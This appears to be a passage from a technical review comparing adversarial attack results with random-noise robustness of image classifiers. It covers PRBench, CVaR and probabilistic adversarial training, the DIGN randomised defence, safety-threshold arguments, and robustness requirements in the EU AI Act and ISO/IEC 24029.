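PRBench may understate what noise training can do, because its uniform training noise was weak, with a standard deviation of only about 0.018 per pixel value. Ford and colleagues used training noise as strong as σ = 0.15 and found that noise training increased tolerance for noise more than adversarial training did. In PRBench itself, training on Gaussian instead of uniform noise raised robustness to uniform noise at 0.12 from 70.48% to 85.32%.

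The Gaussian noise probably had a greater Euclidean length than the uniform noise. Zhang and colleagues say only that they kept it within the same limit, but their results suggest that they set the standard deviation equal to the limit and clipped larger values. Such noise would be about 24% longer than uniform noise, so Gaussian noise with a limit of 0.08 would be almost the same length as uniform noise with a limit of 0.1. The standard network's robustness was 61.88% with that Gaussian noise and 61.65% with that uniform noise. For the PGD-trained network and the networks trained on uniform and Gaussian noise, the two figures differed by at most 0.15 percentage points. This is good evidence for Sutton and colleagues' view that the length of pixel noise matters much more than the shape of its distribution.

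### Counting images the network already gets wrong

PRBench measures probabilistic robustness only on images that the network classifies correctly before noise is added. The adversarially trained network's score therefore excludes the roughly 16% of clean images it gets wrong, but its accuracy under attack counts all test images.

Multiplying probabilistic robustness by clean accuracy gives the share of all test images that a network gets right both before and after random noise. For the ResNet-18, the results under uniform noise are:

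| Training | 0.03 | 0.08 | 0.1 | 0.12 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Standard | 92.6% | 72.3% | 58.5% | 44.6% |
| On uniform noise | 93.3% | 85.6% | 77.5% | 66.4% |
| On Gaussian noise | 92.8% | 89.8% | 86.0% | 79.6% |
| Adversarial, with PGD | 83.5% | 82.1% | 81.0% | 79.5% |

At a noise limit of 0.03, which is also the size of the attacks, the standard network beats the adversarially trained one by 9 percentage points, but at 0.12 it trails by 35. Someone who used AutoAttack to choose between them would pick the adversarially trained network, which is better under strong noise but worse under weak noise. The network trained on Gaussian noise does at least as well as the adversarially trained one at all four limits. Under Gaussian test noise, which has longer noise vectors, the Gaussian-trained network still leads at 0.08 but falls behind at 0.1.

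Both ways of counting are valid. The conditional figure measures how often noise spoils a correct answer. The other figure also includes the errors a system makes without noise, so it shows how many images the system handles correctly.

The ranking also depends on the architecture. PRBench includes five pretrained vision transformers, which Zhang and colleagues trained further on CIFAR-10. This table compares them with the ResNet-18 under uniform noise at 0.12. AutoAttack reduced all six standard networks to 0% accuracy.

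| Network | Probabilistic robustness, standard training | Right before and after noise, standard | Accuracy under AutoAttack, PGD-trained | Right before and after noise, PGD-trained |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ResNet-18 | 47.1% | 44.6% | 46.3% | 79.5% |
| DeiT-Tiny | 73.2% | 70.2% | 42.7% | 75.0% |
| DeiT-Small | 83.7% | 81.4% | 41.9% | 83.3% |
| ViT-Small | 85.9% | 81.7% | 38.5% | 80.3% |
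| ViT-Base | 81.7% | 80.3% | 42.6% | 84.6% |
| ViT-Large | 88.1% | 86.7% | 43.1% | 85.6% |

The standard ViT-Small and ViT-Large get slightly more images right than their adversarially trained versions, even in noise nearly four times the size of the attacks. The standard networks' perturbation risks range from 12% to 53%, although AutoAttack fools all of them on every image.

Attack results were no better at ranking networks that had all trained on adversarial examples. PRBench includes seven such ResNet-18s, trained with different methods. The one with the lowest accuracy under AutoAttack (44.0%) had the highest probabilistic robustness at 0.12 (95.5%), and the rank correlation between the two measures was −0.68. Seven networks whose noise robustness differed by only about two percentage points can't establish a negative relationship, but they do suggest that a few more points of accuracy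 under attack are a poor reason to expect a network to be more robust to noise.

### Training against the worst share of noise

Robey and colleagues designed a training method for cases where rare failures are acceptable. Ordinary noise training lowers the average loss over random perturbations, and adversarial training lowers the maximum loss. Their method lowers the average loss over the worst fraction ρ of perturbations, known in finance as conditional value at risk (CVaR). For example, if 95 of 100 noisy copies of an image have a loss of 0.1 and the other five have a loss of 3, the ordinary average is 0.245, but the average of the worst 5% is 3. Training with ρ = 5% therefore concentrates on those five copies.

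For continuous losses, sorting isn't necessary, because the worst-share average equals

min over α of { α + E[max(ℓ − α, 0)] / ρ }.

The best α is the loss that only a share ρ of perturbations exceed. During training, the algorithm draws a batch of random perturbations for each image, so it doesn't need to search for an attack. It takes a few gradient steps to adjust α and then updates the network using only the losses above α.

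Robey and colleagues also explain why tolerating a few failures might reduce accuracy so little. They studied the best linear classifier for two Gaussian classes, with noise drawn uniformly from a ball of radius ε. If the classifier must withstand every perturbation in the ball, it loses accuracy, and the loss remains in high dimensions. If it may fail on any fixed share ρ of perturbations above zero, the loss shrinks in proportion to 1/√D, where D is the number of dimensions. This is because a random direction in high dimensions is usually almost parallel to the classifier's boundary. With 3,072 dimensions, 99% of the ball is on the correct side of a flat boundary only 0.042ε from its center. They also proved that, for some learning problems, tolerating a small share of failures greatly reduces the number of training examples needed.

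On CIFAR-10, the method produced a much sharper disagreement between attacks and noise than noise training had. The limit was again 8/255. The fourth column counts all test images, and the last divides it by clean accuracy to approximate PRBench's way of counting:

| Training | Accuracy without noise | Accuracy under PGD | All images with a risk of at most 1% | As a share of correct images |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
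| Standard | 94.38% | 1.25% | 79.17% | 83.9% |
| Adversarial, with PGD | 84.38% | 47.07% | 82.32% | 97.6% |
| Worst-share (CVaR) | 93.82% | 0.71% | 88.55% | 94.4% |

The CVaR network, which almost always failed under attack, had the largest share of images with a low noise risk. Dividing by clean accuracy, to compare only correctly classified images, puts the adversarially trained network ahead again, but this advantage is too small to make up for the 9 percentage points of clean accuracy it lost.

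Robey and colleagues include misclassified images in their average. Zhang and colleagues call this a potential inconsistency and leave such images out of PRBench, arguing that a network that keeps giving the same wrong label isn't robust in any useful sense. But the published formula compares each prediction with the true label, so an image that stays misclassified counts as a failure. Zhang and colleagues also quote another paper's view that a misclassified image should have a robustness of 0, but that would keep the image in the average, much as Robey and colleagues do.

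PRBench's own CVaR network performed quite differently. It had only 89.91% clean accuracy and was less robust to noise at every limit than the network trained on uniform noise, although training took 20 times as long. One possible reason is the choice of ρ, since Robey and colleagues found that a smaller ρ raised accuracy under attack and lowered clean accuracy. Against 20-step PGD, the CVaR network was 33.45% accurate, compared with 0.05% for the noise-trained one. AutoAttack, a stronger attack, reduced both to 0%. An evaluator who relied on PGD would therefore have preferred the CVaR network, even though it was less robust to noise and no more accurate under AutoAttack.

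### Training on wide failure regions

The other approach keeps adversarial examples in training but chooses them differently. Zhao (2025), in *Probabilistic Robustness in Deep Learning*, pointed out that noise-based training does little for accuracy under attack and proposed an adversarial training method aimed at noise risk. Ordinary adversarial training looks for the tallest peak in the loss. Zhao wanted the widest one, so that correcting it would remove as many failures as possible. Formally, the search looks for the perturbation δ within the limit that maximises

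k, such that every point within distance k of x + δ is misclassified.

AT-PR, which Zhang and colleagues introduced in 2025, approximates this search. It runs PGD from several starting points (five in PRBench), estimates how far the errors extend around each adversarial example, and trains on the example whose errors extend furthest.

The width of such a neighbourhood is a weak guide to how often noise lands in it. On CIFAR-10, even a ball of misclassified images with 90% of the noise ball's radius would fill less than one part in 10^140 of the noise ball's volume. Training on the widest region could still help by moving a boundary that noise crosses elsewhere, but the region itself would contain only a tiny share of the possible perturbations.

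The measured gains were small. On PRBench's ResNet-18, AT-PR had a probabilistic robustness of 95.46% under noise at 0.12, compared with 94.85% for PGD training. Its clean accuracy was 2.5 percentage points higher, and its accuracy under AutoAttack was 2.3 points lower. Each pass through the training data took 160 seconds, against 30 for PGD training. KL-PGD, a simpler variant that creates attacks by pushing the network's output probabilities away from those for the clean image, took 27 seconds. It classified 82.9% of test images correctly both before and after noise at 0.12, slightly more than AT-PR's 82.4%.

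#### Sampling adversarial examples instead of maximising the loss

*Probabilistic Adversarial Training*, from September 2026, replaces the search for the worst perturbation with random sampling. The method, PAT, draws training examples from a distribution that favours images close to the original and images with a high loss. It samples them with Langevin dynamics, which adds random noise to each gradient step, and then gives examples with extreme losses slightly less weight.

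The paper derives this method from a lower bound on probabilistic robustness. Let p be the noise distribution around the image and let v be a distribution proportional to e^(cℓ), which favours images with a high loss ℓ. With Z the constant that makes v add up to 1, and H(p) the entropy of p, the bound is

probabilistic robustness ≥ 1 − [log Z − H(p) − KL(p‖v)] / γ,

where KL(p‖v) measures how different the two distributions are and γ is the smallest value of cℓ at any misclassified point. The paper interprets this as a reason to push p and v apart. But writing out the KL term makes Z and the entropy cancel, and the bound becomes

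perturbation risk ≤ (average loss under noise) / (smallest loss at any error).

This is Markov's inequality. The paper treats γ as a constant, so improving the bound means lowering the average loss on noisy images, which is ordinary noise training. The paper's convergence theorem is consistent with this, since with enough samples per image the method's gradient approaches the gradient of the average loss under noise.

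In practice, PAT instead draws one adversarial example per image and sets the weights using a much smaller number than c, such as 0.001. At that value, an example with a loss of 5 gets only half a per cent less weight than one with a loss of 0.1. This is closer to adversarial training on sampled attacks than to the noise training implied by the bound, so PAT's results need to be judged separately from the bound.

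These are the results for a ResNet-18, in per cent. TRADES and MART are forms of adversarial training that also penalise differences between the network's outputs for clean and attacked images. The noise scale of 0.2 is the largest in the paper.

| Training | CIFAR-10, accuracy under PGD | CIFAR-10, robustness to noise at 0.2 | CIFAR-100, accuracy under PGD | CIFAR-100, robustness to noise at 0.2 |
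| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| PGD | 45.80 | 77.03 | 22.48 | 46.90 |
| TRADES | 48.78 | 77.33 | 26.74 | 56.24 |
| MART | 51.30 | 78.29 | 26.88 | 51.76 |
| AT-PR | 40.58 | 78.22 | 21.48 | 47.64 |
| PAT | 32.53 | 80.62 | 17.50 | 59.78 |

PAT had the lowest accuracy under attack in this table and the highest robustness to noise. Differences in clean accuracy don't explain this reversal. On CIFAR-10, clean accuracy was 82.44% for PAT and 82.00% for PGD training, which puts the share of images classified correctly both before and after noise was added at 66.5% for PAT and 63.2% for PGD training. PAT's advantage appears mostly in strong noise. At a noise scale of 0.1, it beat the best earlier method on CIFAR-10 by less than 0.2 percentage points.

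Most of the gain seems to come from the sampling. Without the weights, PAT still reached 79.81% on CIFAR-10 and 59.83% on CIFAR-100. On a larger network the weights appeared to add about three percentage points, but applying the same weights to PGD training on the CIFAR-10 ResNet-18 lowered robustness by one point. The weights are nearly equal, so ordinary variation between training runs may account for some of these differences.

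The same experiments include networks trained on one-step FGSM attacks. The CIFAR-10 ResNet-18 trained this way was 0.01% accurate under PGD, about the same as the standard network, but its robustness at a noise scale of 0.1 was 88.88%, compared with 49.82% for the standard network. Training on attacks can therefore greatly reduce noise errors without protecting the network against stronger attacks.

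### Whether noise robustness needs separate training methods

Zhang and colleagues cautiously propose the "bold hypothesis" that separate training methods for probabilistic robustness may have little practical use, because strong adversarial training already provides it. Their evidence is that adversarial training generally beat noise training and the CVaR method on both kinds of robustness. AT-PR did well too, but it is itself a form of adversarial training.

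The hypothesis is plausible for someone who needs protection against attacks anyway, but the case for it is much weaker if noise is the only concern. In PRBench, training on noise took a tenth as long as PGD training and left clean accuracy about 10 percentage points higher. The network trained on Gaussian noise also classified more images correctly than the PGD-trained network in weak and moderate uniform noise, and about as many in the strongest. PAT, which shares two authors with PRBench, later did better than standard adversarial training in strong noise but worse under attack.

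Adversarial training also generalises less well from training images to test images. PRBench reports that robustness to noise at 0.03 was 11.4 percentage points lower on test images than on training images for PGD training, and 4.8 points lower for training on uniform noise. These gaps can't refer to correctly classified images alone, because the PGD-trained network's robustness on those was 99.63%, which allows a gap of at most 0.37 points. The figures make sense if they count all images, in which case they mainly reflect the larger drop in ordinary accuracy. Zhang and colleagues also argue mathematically that the CVaR objective, which includes noise training as a special case, varies more smoothly during training than the maximum loss does.

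The evidence is weakest for rare failures. An image that never fails in 100 draws could still have a 3% risk of failure. PRBench therefore can't show whether adversarial training reduces an image's risk from one in a thousand to one in a million, a reduction that might matter more than the average in some applications.

### A randomised defence with a large gain under attack

Ye, Wang and Zhou (2026), in *DIGN*, report what may be another case where the two kinds of robustness do not move together. Their defence adds fresh Gaussian noise with σ = 0.1 to every image before classifying it. They freeze the weights of an adversarially trained network, add small adjustable functions before its activations, and train only those functions, using attacks on the noisy network. The full version also smooths the noisy image with 50 passes of a filter designed to preserve edges.

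The defence always adds Gaussian noise, so its accuracy on unattacked images is its accuracy in that noise. Ye and colleagues compared their unfiltered version on CIFAR-10 with a similar network trained from scratch on attacks and noise together. The network trained from scratch was slightly more accurate on unattacked images (84.21% compared with 82.97%) but far less accurate under AutoAttack (45.95% compared with 69.99%). If these figures are right, two networks can perform about equally well in noise and still differ by 24 percentage points under attack.

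This depends on whether the attack was equally strong against both. The attacker knows the whole defence but must choose one perturbation before the noise is drawn. Ye and colleagues therefore averaged the gradient over 20 noise draws at each step, which is standard for randomised defences. They also used the version of AutoAttack designed for such defences, a combination of two gradient-based attacks.

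Averaging gradients works much less well against DIGN. Ye and colleagues compared gradients computed for the same image with different noise draws. The average cosine between two such gradients was 0.51 for the network trained from scratch and 0.001 for unfiltered DIGN, so DIGN's gradients had almost no direction in common. If all the gradients have about the same length, the average of 20 has a cosine of about 0.98 with the true mean gradient for the network trained from scratch, but only about 0.14 for DIGN. Reaching 0.9 for DIGN would take more than 4,000 draws per step. An attack does better than a single average suggests because it accumulates information over its steps, but it is still at a large disadvantage.

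The results fit this explanation. Unfiltered DIGN's accuracy under 20-step PGD fell from 74.90% with five draws per gradient to 70.33% with 20 and 68.67% with 30, and it was still falling. Part of the 24-point difference may therefore arise because the attack missed some adversarial examples.

The full version held up better, losing only 0.8 percentage points between five and 30 draws. It was 76.11% accurate under AutoAttack and 75.69% under the gradient-free Square Attack. These results make it less likely that misleading gradients explain the whole effect. However, Square Attack also averaged only 20 noisy predictions for each change it tried, and much larger samples might reveal more errors. The DIGN results are so far only suggestive evidence that accuracy under attack can rise without a gain in accuracy under random noise.

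### From trained networks to individual images

Training experiments compare averages over many images and several networks. Even when adversarial training reduces both attack success and noise risk, an adversarial example found for one image may not measure that image's noise risk. Training changes the whole network, so it could move both the nearest decision boundary and the regions that noise reaches without making the relationship between them constant.

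AutoAttack found an adversarial example within 8/255 of every image that PRBench's standard ResNet-18 had classified correctly. Under uniform noise with the same limit, the network misclassified about 90% of these images in at most one draw out of 100, and 5% in more than ten. At least 60% of all the noise errors came from the 10% of images that it misclassified more than once. The attack result could not identify these images, because the attack succeeded on all of them.

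The average noise risk of an attackable image also depends on how the network was trained. It was 2.4% for the standard network and 0.9% for the network trained on uniform noise. For the PGD-trained network, it was at most about 0.8%, assuming AutoAttack found every image that had an adversarial example. Estimating even the average risk from a successful attack therefore requires knowing how the network was trained.

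The length of the smallest successful perturbation might separate fragile images from safe ones, but PRBench recorded only whether attacks within a fixed size limit succeeded. A direct test would measure that length and the noise risk for the same images on each trained network, then check whether one formula relates the two across all the networks.

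## Arguments about which risk a safety assessment should measure

An attack's success rate is a poor estimate of how often random noise fools a classifier, but assessors may still have good reasons to run attacks where nobody expects an attacker. They rarely know what noise a classifier will receive, and a worst-case test doesn't require them to know. The objection is that such a test may be stricter than most applications need.

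### Passing a worst-case test

Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019), in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, give three reasons to test classifiers with attacks: a real attacker may exist, adversarial examples reveal a gap between machines and people, and real environments contain randomness that is hard to predict. The last reason applies even without an attacker. They imagine a system that fails once in a billion trials. A million random trials would have just under a 0.1% chance of revealing this, so the system would probably look like one that never fails. They argue that if a powerful attacker can't make the system fail, this is strong evidence that it "will not misbehave due to any unforeseen randomness".

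This argument is attractive because the tester doesn't need to know the noise distribution. A classifier that is robust to every perturbation within the limit is also robust to any noise that stays within it, while a noise test covers only the kind of noise the tester sampled.

However, the argument applies only to images that pass the adversarial test. Ordinary classifiers fail on nearly every image, and even the adversarially trained ResNet-18 of Zhang and colleagues failed on almost half. An image may also pass only because the attack was too weak. Standard attacks with default settings may miss a defence's errors, so Carlini and colleagues recommend designing new attacks for each defence.

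Passing a test that limits the size of changes also doesn't show how a classifier handles changes outside that limit. In *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018) point out that shifting an image by one pixel is a subtle change to a person but usually a large perturbation in any ℓp norm. They also tested the adversarially trained MNIST network of Mądry and colleagues, which had withstood many attempts to break it with changes of up to 0.3 per pixel value. They drew lines of random orientation across the digits, without using any knowledge of the network, but needed a median of only six tries to cause an error. If every digit had the same risk, each random line would have had a chance of roughly 11% to 13% of causing an error.

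### Rare failures and large exposure

Rare failures matter more when a classifier makes many decisions. A camera that records 30 frames a second produces 108,000 frames an hour. If each frame gets fresh noise and has a one in a million chance of being misclassified, the classifier makes an error about every nine hours on average. With a thousand such cameras, there would be an error about every 33 seconds. At Carlini and colleagues' rate of one in a billion, a single camera would go about a year between errors, but a thousand cameras would still have one about every nine hours.

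The spread of errors over time depends on the assumption that each frame has fresh noise. If the noise instead stays the same for a whole second, and the scene barely changes in that time, the average share of wrong frames is still one in a million, but the errors come in runs of 30, about 12 days apart. A system that ignores a single wrong frame might not cope with a full second of them.

This example is a good reason to care about rare failures, but a weaker reason to look for them with attacks. An attack can succeed whether the chance that random noise fools the classifier on an image is one in a million or one in a trillion, so telling these risks apart takes a rare-event estimator. At 30 frames a second, the first risk means an error about every nine hours and the second an error about every thousand years.

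### Whether the attacks are realistic

Gilmer and colleagues object that most research on small perturbations doesn't correspond to any real threat, though they criticize only work that claims to improve security. Such work usually assumes that the attacker receives a randomly chosen image and may change it only slightly. Gilmer and colleagues looked for a real product or service where an attacker would have to make unnoticeable changes, and found no compelling example.

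A common example is an altered stop sign that fools a self-driving car. Gilmer and colleagues note that an attacker could knock the sign over or put a bag over it, which takes no knowledge of machine learning. Signs also blow over in the wind, and some pedestrians wear shirts with road signs printed on them. Designers must therefore build cars that can handle missing and misleading signs. Gilmer and colleagues doubt that resisting tiny perturbations is worth making more errors on ordinary stop signs.

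"Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research" describes a "test set attack", in which the attacker changes nothing and hopes that the classifier gets the original image wrong. Many defences, including adversarial training, increase the error rate on unaltered images and so make this attack more likely to succeed.

Carlini and colleagues agree that ℓp limits don't match real threats well, but value them because they let researchers define and measure robustness precisely. They add that a classifier that isn't robust to small ℓp perturbations will almost certainly not be robust under more realistic threat models. This is plausible for attackers, since an attacker with more freedom can usually still make the small change. The claim doesn't extend to random noise, which isn't aimed in the direction that causes the error.

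Ian Goodfellow, who co-wrote both papers, disagrees with part of the argument in Gilmer and colleagues' paper. His co-authors on that paper suggest that a classifier with errors in a larger volume of the input space should be easier to attack. Goodfellow replies that this volume is usually irrelevant. In ordinary use, it matters how often the classifier encounters inputs it gets wrong. For security, it also matters whether attackers can easily find and repeat the error. FGSM produces a single point for each image, which has no volume, yet most undefended classifiers get that point wrong.

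Goodfellow suggests weighting accuracy with and without an attacker by how often an attacker is likely to be present. In the paper's example, one defence was worth using only if attackers were present at least 7.1% of the time. Applying the same calculation to the accuracy of Zhang and colleagues' standard and PGD-trained ResNet-18s under AutoAttack and on unaltered images gives a break-even point of about 19%. The break-even point is about 16% if all the images without an attacker contain uniform noise of up to 8/255. If there is never an attacker, accuracy under attack gets no weight, so attack results could matter only as evidence about something else, such as noise.

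### Acceptable risk instead of zero risk

Researchers who study probabilistic robustness argue that many applications don't need a classifier to withstand every perturbation. According to Zhao, worst-case tests are often unnecessary where nobody is attacking the system, and keeping the risk below an acceptable threshold is enough. Robey and colleagues compare this with control theory and operations research, where designers often require a constraint to hold with high probability instead of always, because a few rare events can account for most of the drawbacks of a worst-case design.

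Choosing the threshold is difficult because safety depends on the whole system. Zhao notes that a classifier's error rate leaves out backups, fail-safes and human oversight. The appropriate unit also varies, from failures per hour for flight control software to the probability that a nuclear plant's emergency shutdown system fails when needed. Standards such as IEC 61508, which covers electronic safety systems, set limits in these units.

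The least demanding of the four levels in IEC 61508 allows a continuously operating safety function fewer than one dangerous failure per 100,000 hours. At 30 frames a second, 100,000 hours is about 11 billion frames. If every wrong frame were a dangerous failure, the risk per frame would have to be below about one in 11 billion. If a dangerous failure required three wrong frames in a row, and each frame had fresh noise, a risk of about one in 2,200 per frame would be low enough. Noise that lasted for several frames would remove most of the benefit of requiring three wrong frames. According to Zhao, finding a rigorous way to turn classifier risks into system risks is an open research problem.

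Defenders of worst-case tests can reply that a very low risk is hard to establish without knowing the noise precisely. To show with 95% confidence that the risk is below one in 11 billion, a tester would have to try over 30 billion random perturbations without finding an error. Rare-event methods need far fewer, but their estimates still depend on the assumed noise. In the half-space model, a classifier that just meets this limit would fail almost 600 times as often if the real noise were 20% stronger than assumed. A worst-case guarantee that covered the stronger noise would avoid this problem, but few classifiers have one.

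### Noise with structure

Uniform noise on a sphere is a substitute for the disturbances that affect a camera's images. It makes every direction equally likely, whereas *Suppress and Diversify* (2026) notes that fog and blur have patterns that extend across the whole image. Disturbances can also depend on the picture. *Non-Parametric Probabilistic Robustness* cites noise that is stronger in dark regions and motion blur that depends on an object's speed. Other disturbances, such as temperature drift in the camera, may affect all pictures alike.

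The structure of the noise can change the error rate even if its length stays the same. Suppose a CIFAR-10 classifier has a flat boundary and gets 1% of noisy copies of an image wrong. Now suppose the pixels in each four-by-four block share one random change per colour channel, so the noise has 192 independent values instead of 3,072. If the direction straight to the boundary is also constant within each block, the error rate rises to 28%. If that direction instead averages to zero within every block, the noise never causes an error, even though the adversarial distance is the same.

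#### Learned noise

*Non-Parametric Probabilistic Robustness* searches for a harmful noise distribution instead of choosing one in advance. A small network, trained to make the classifier's correct answers less secure, sets the parameters of a mixture of Gaussian distributions. The method draws a low-resolution pattern from this mixture, enlarges it smoothly to the size of the image and keeps every change within an ℓ∞ limit. The noise distribution can be the same for every image or depend on the image, its correct label or both.

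These are the shares of correctly classified CIFAR-10 images that a ResNet-18 still got right, in per cent:

| Perturbation | 4/255 | 8/255 | 16/255 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Uniform noise | 99.71 | 99.30 | 97.26 |
| Learned noise, same for all images | 97.51 | 91.10 | 73.25 |
| Learned noise, depends on the label | 95.57 | 86.51 | 64.88 |
| Learned noise, depends on the image | 98.67 | 95.01 | 84.17 |
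| Learned noise, depends on both | 96.77 | 90.98 | 76.27 |
| PGD attack, ten steps | 34.91 | 6.33 | 0.05 |

At 8/255, the most harmful learned noise caused about 19 times as many errors as uniform noise, so testing with uniform noise could make a classifier look much safer than it is. But PGD caused about seven times as many errors as that learned noise, so attack success would still greatly overstate the risk from random noise.

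The learned noise was not measured from any camera. The method searches for harmful noise, so its results should fall somewhere between ordinary noise and an attack. If it could choose any distribution, it would put all the probability on the worst perturbation and become an attack. The figures also don't give the true minimum for the distributions it can choose from. Noise that may depend on both the image and the label should be at least as harmful as noise that depends only on the label, because the first kind includes the second. The first kind was less harmful at all three limits, so the search must have missed worse distributions.

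The same paper tested four networks on each of three datasets at 16/255, so its results can show whether attacks rank networks in the same order as noise does. AutoAttack reduced every network's accuracy to practically 0%, so it could not rank them, but a weak PGD attack with three steps could. On CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, the rank correlation between accuracy under this weak attack and accuracy under learned noise was 0.8, compared with 0.4 for uniform noise. On Tiny ImageNet, a reduced version of ImageNet, the attack ranked the networks exactly as uniform noise did, but its correlation with learned noise was only 0.4. Four networks per dataset are too few to say which kind of noise an attack predicts better, and the answer evidently depends on the dataset.

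#### Simulated and real weather

*Are Synthetic Corruptions A Reliable Proxy For Real-World Corruptions?* (2025) compared the accuracy of various models under computer-generated corruptions with their accuracy on ACDC, a set of driving photographs taken in fog, rain, snow and darkness. The models label every pixel of a street scene instead of the whole picture. The correlation was 0.78 to 0.86 for accuracy averaged over classes and 0.69 to 0.77 for accuracy over all pixels. Accuracy under simulated corruptions therefore accounted for roughly half to three quarters of the variation in accuracy between models on the real photographs. Simulated corruptions are useful for comparing models, but not precise enough to replace real photographs in a safety assessment.

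These correlations don't show that attack results would predict errors in real weather, because the comparison used corruptions, not attacks. Other findings give reason to doubt that attack results would predict those errors. *Useful nonrobust features are ubiquitous in biomedical images* (2026) points out that image features that tiny adversarial changes can overturn aren't necessarily fragile under other changes. In Ford and colleagues' experiments, adversarial training helped with several corruptions but greatly reduced accuracy under severe loss of contrast. Other researchers have found that adversarial training can make a network less robust to changes in the data, although *On the Effects of Adversarial Perturbations on Distribution Robustness* (2026) identified exceptions when the attacks were small.

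Gilmer and colleagues recommend testing classifiers on types of image change that developers did not use in training. They consider this more reliable than measuring worst-case robustness, because later attacks had broken 18 published defences. However, good results on one held-out change don't guarantee good results on another.

### What rules and standards ask for

The EU's AI Act treats ordinary faults and deliberate attacks separately. *Article 15*, as published on the European Commission's website, requires high-risk AI systems to have an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. Paragraph 4 requires them to be "as resilient as possible" to errors, faults and inconsistencies, including those in their environment, and includes backups as one solution. Paragraph 5, on cybersecurity, calls for measures against adversarial examples "where appropriate".

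Neither paragraph specifies a worst-case or a statistical test, a size of perturbation or an acceptable failure rate. Paragraph 2 requires the Commission to encourage the development of benchmarks and measurement methods. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 15* page, providers must comply with the article from 2 December 2027 for the high-risk uses listed in Annex III of the Act, such as recruitment, and from 2 August 2028 for AI in the regulated products covered by Annex I, such as machinery.

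The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) publish a series on neural network robustness, ISO/IEC 24029, that is more specific about methods. Part 1, a technical report (ISO, 2021), gives an overview of existing methods. Part 2, a full standard (ISO, 2023), covers formal methods, which aim to prove that a robustness property holds.

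In June 2026, ISO still listed Part 3, on statistical methods, as under development, although voting on the draft had closed. The draft from ISO (2025) is dated 8 December 2025, and the British standards body, BSI, published it the following February as *BS ISO/IEC 24029-3* (2026).

The draft includes tests for both random noise and adversarial robustness. For random noise, a tester can estimate the probability of failure with methods such as those of Webb and colleagues or Tit and colleagues. The network counts as robust if this probability is below a critical level that the organisation has set in advance and justified for the application. The draft does not specify a numerical level. For adversarial robustness, the tester measures the share of images misclassified under perturbations of a fixed maximum size, using attacks such as FGSM or PGD. The draft does not suggest converting one result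 into the other.

Some of the draft's other suggestions are less convincing. It proposes low entropy as a sign of robustness. Entropy measures how evenly a network spreads its probability over the classes, so low entropy means high confidence, which Han and colleagues found to be a poor guide to robustness in noise. The draft is more careful about methods that estimate the smallest perturbation able to change a network's answer. It says testers should use these only to compare networks, not "in isolation as an absolute assessment". Even such comparisons can mislead a tester concerned about noise, as they would have with Mądry and colleagues' MNIST network.
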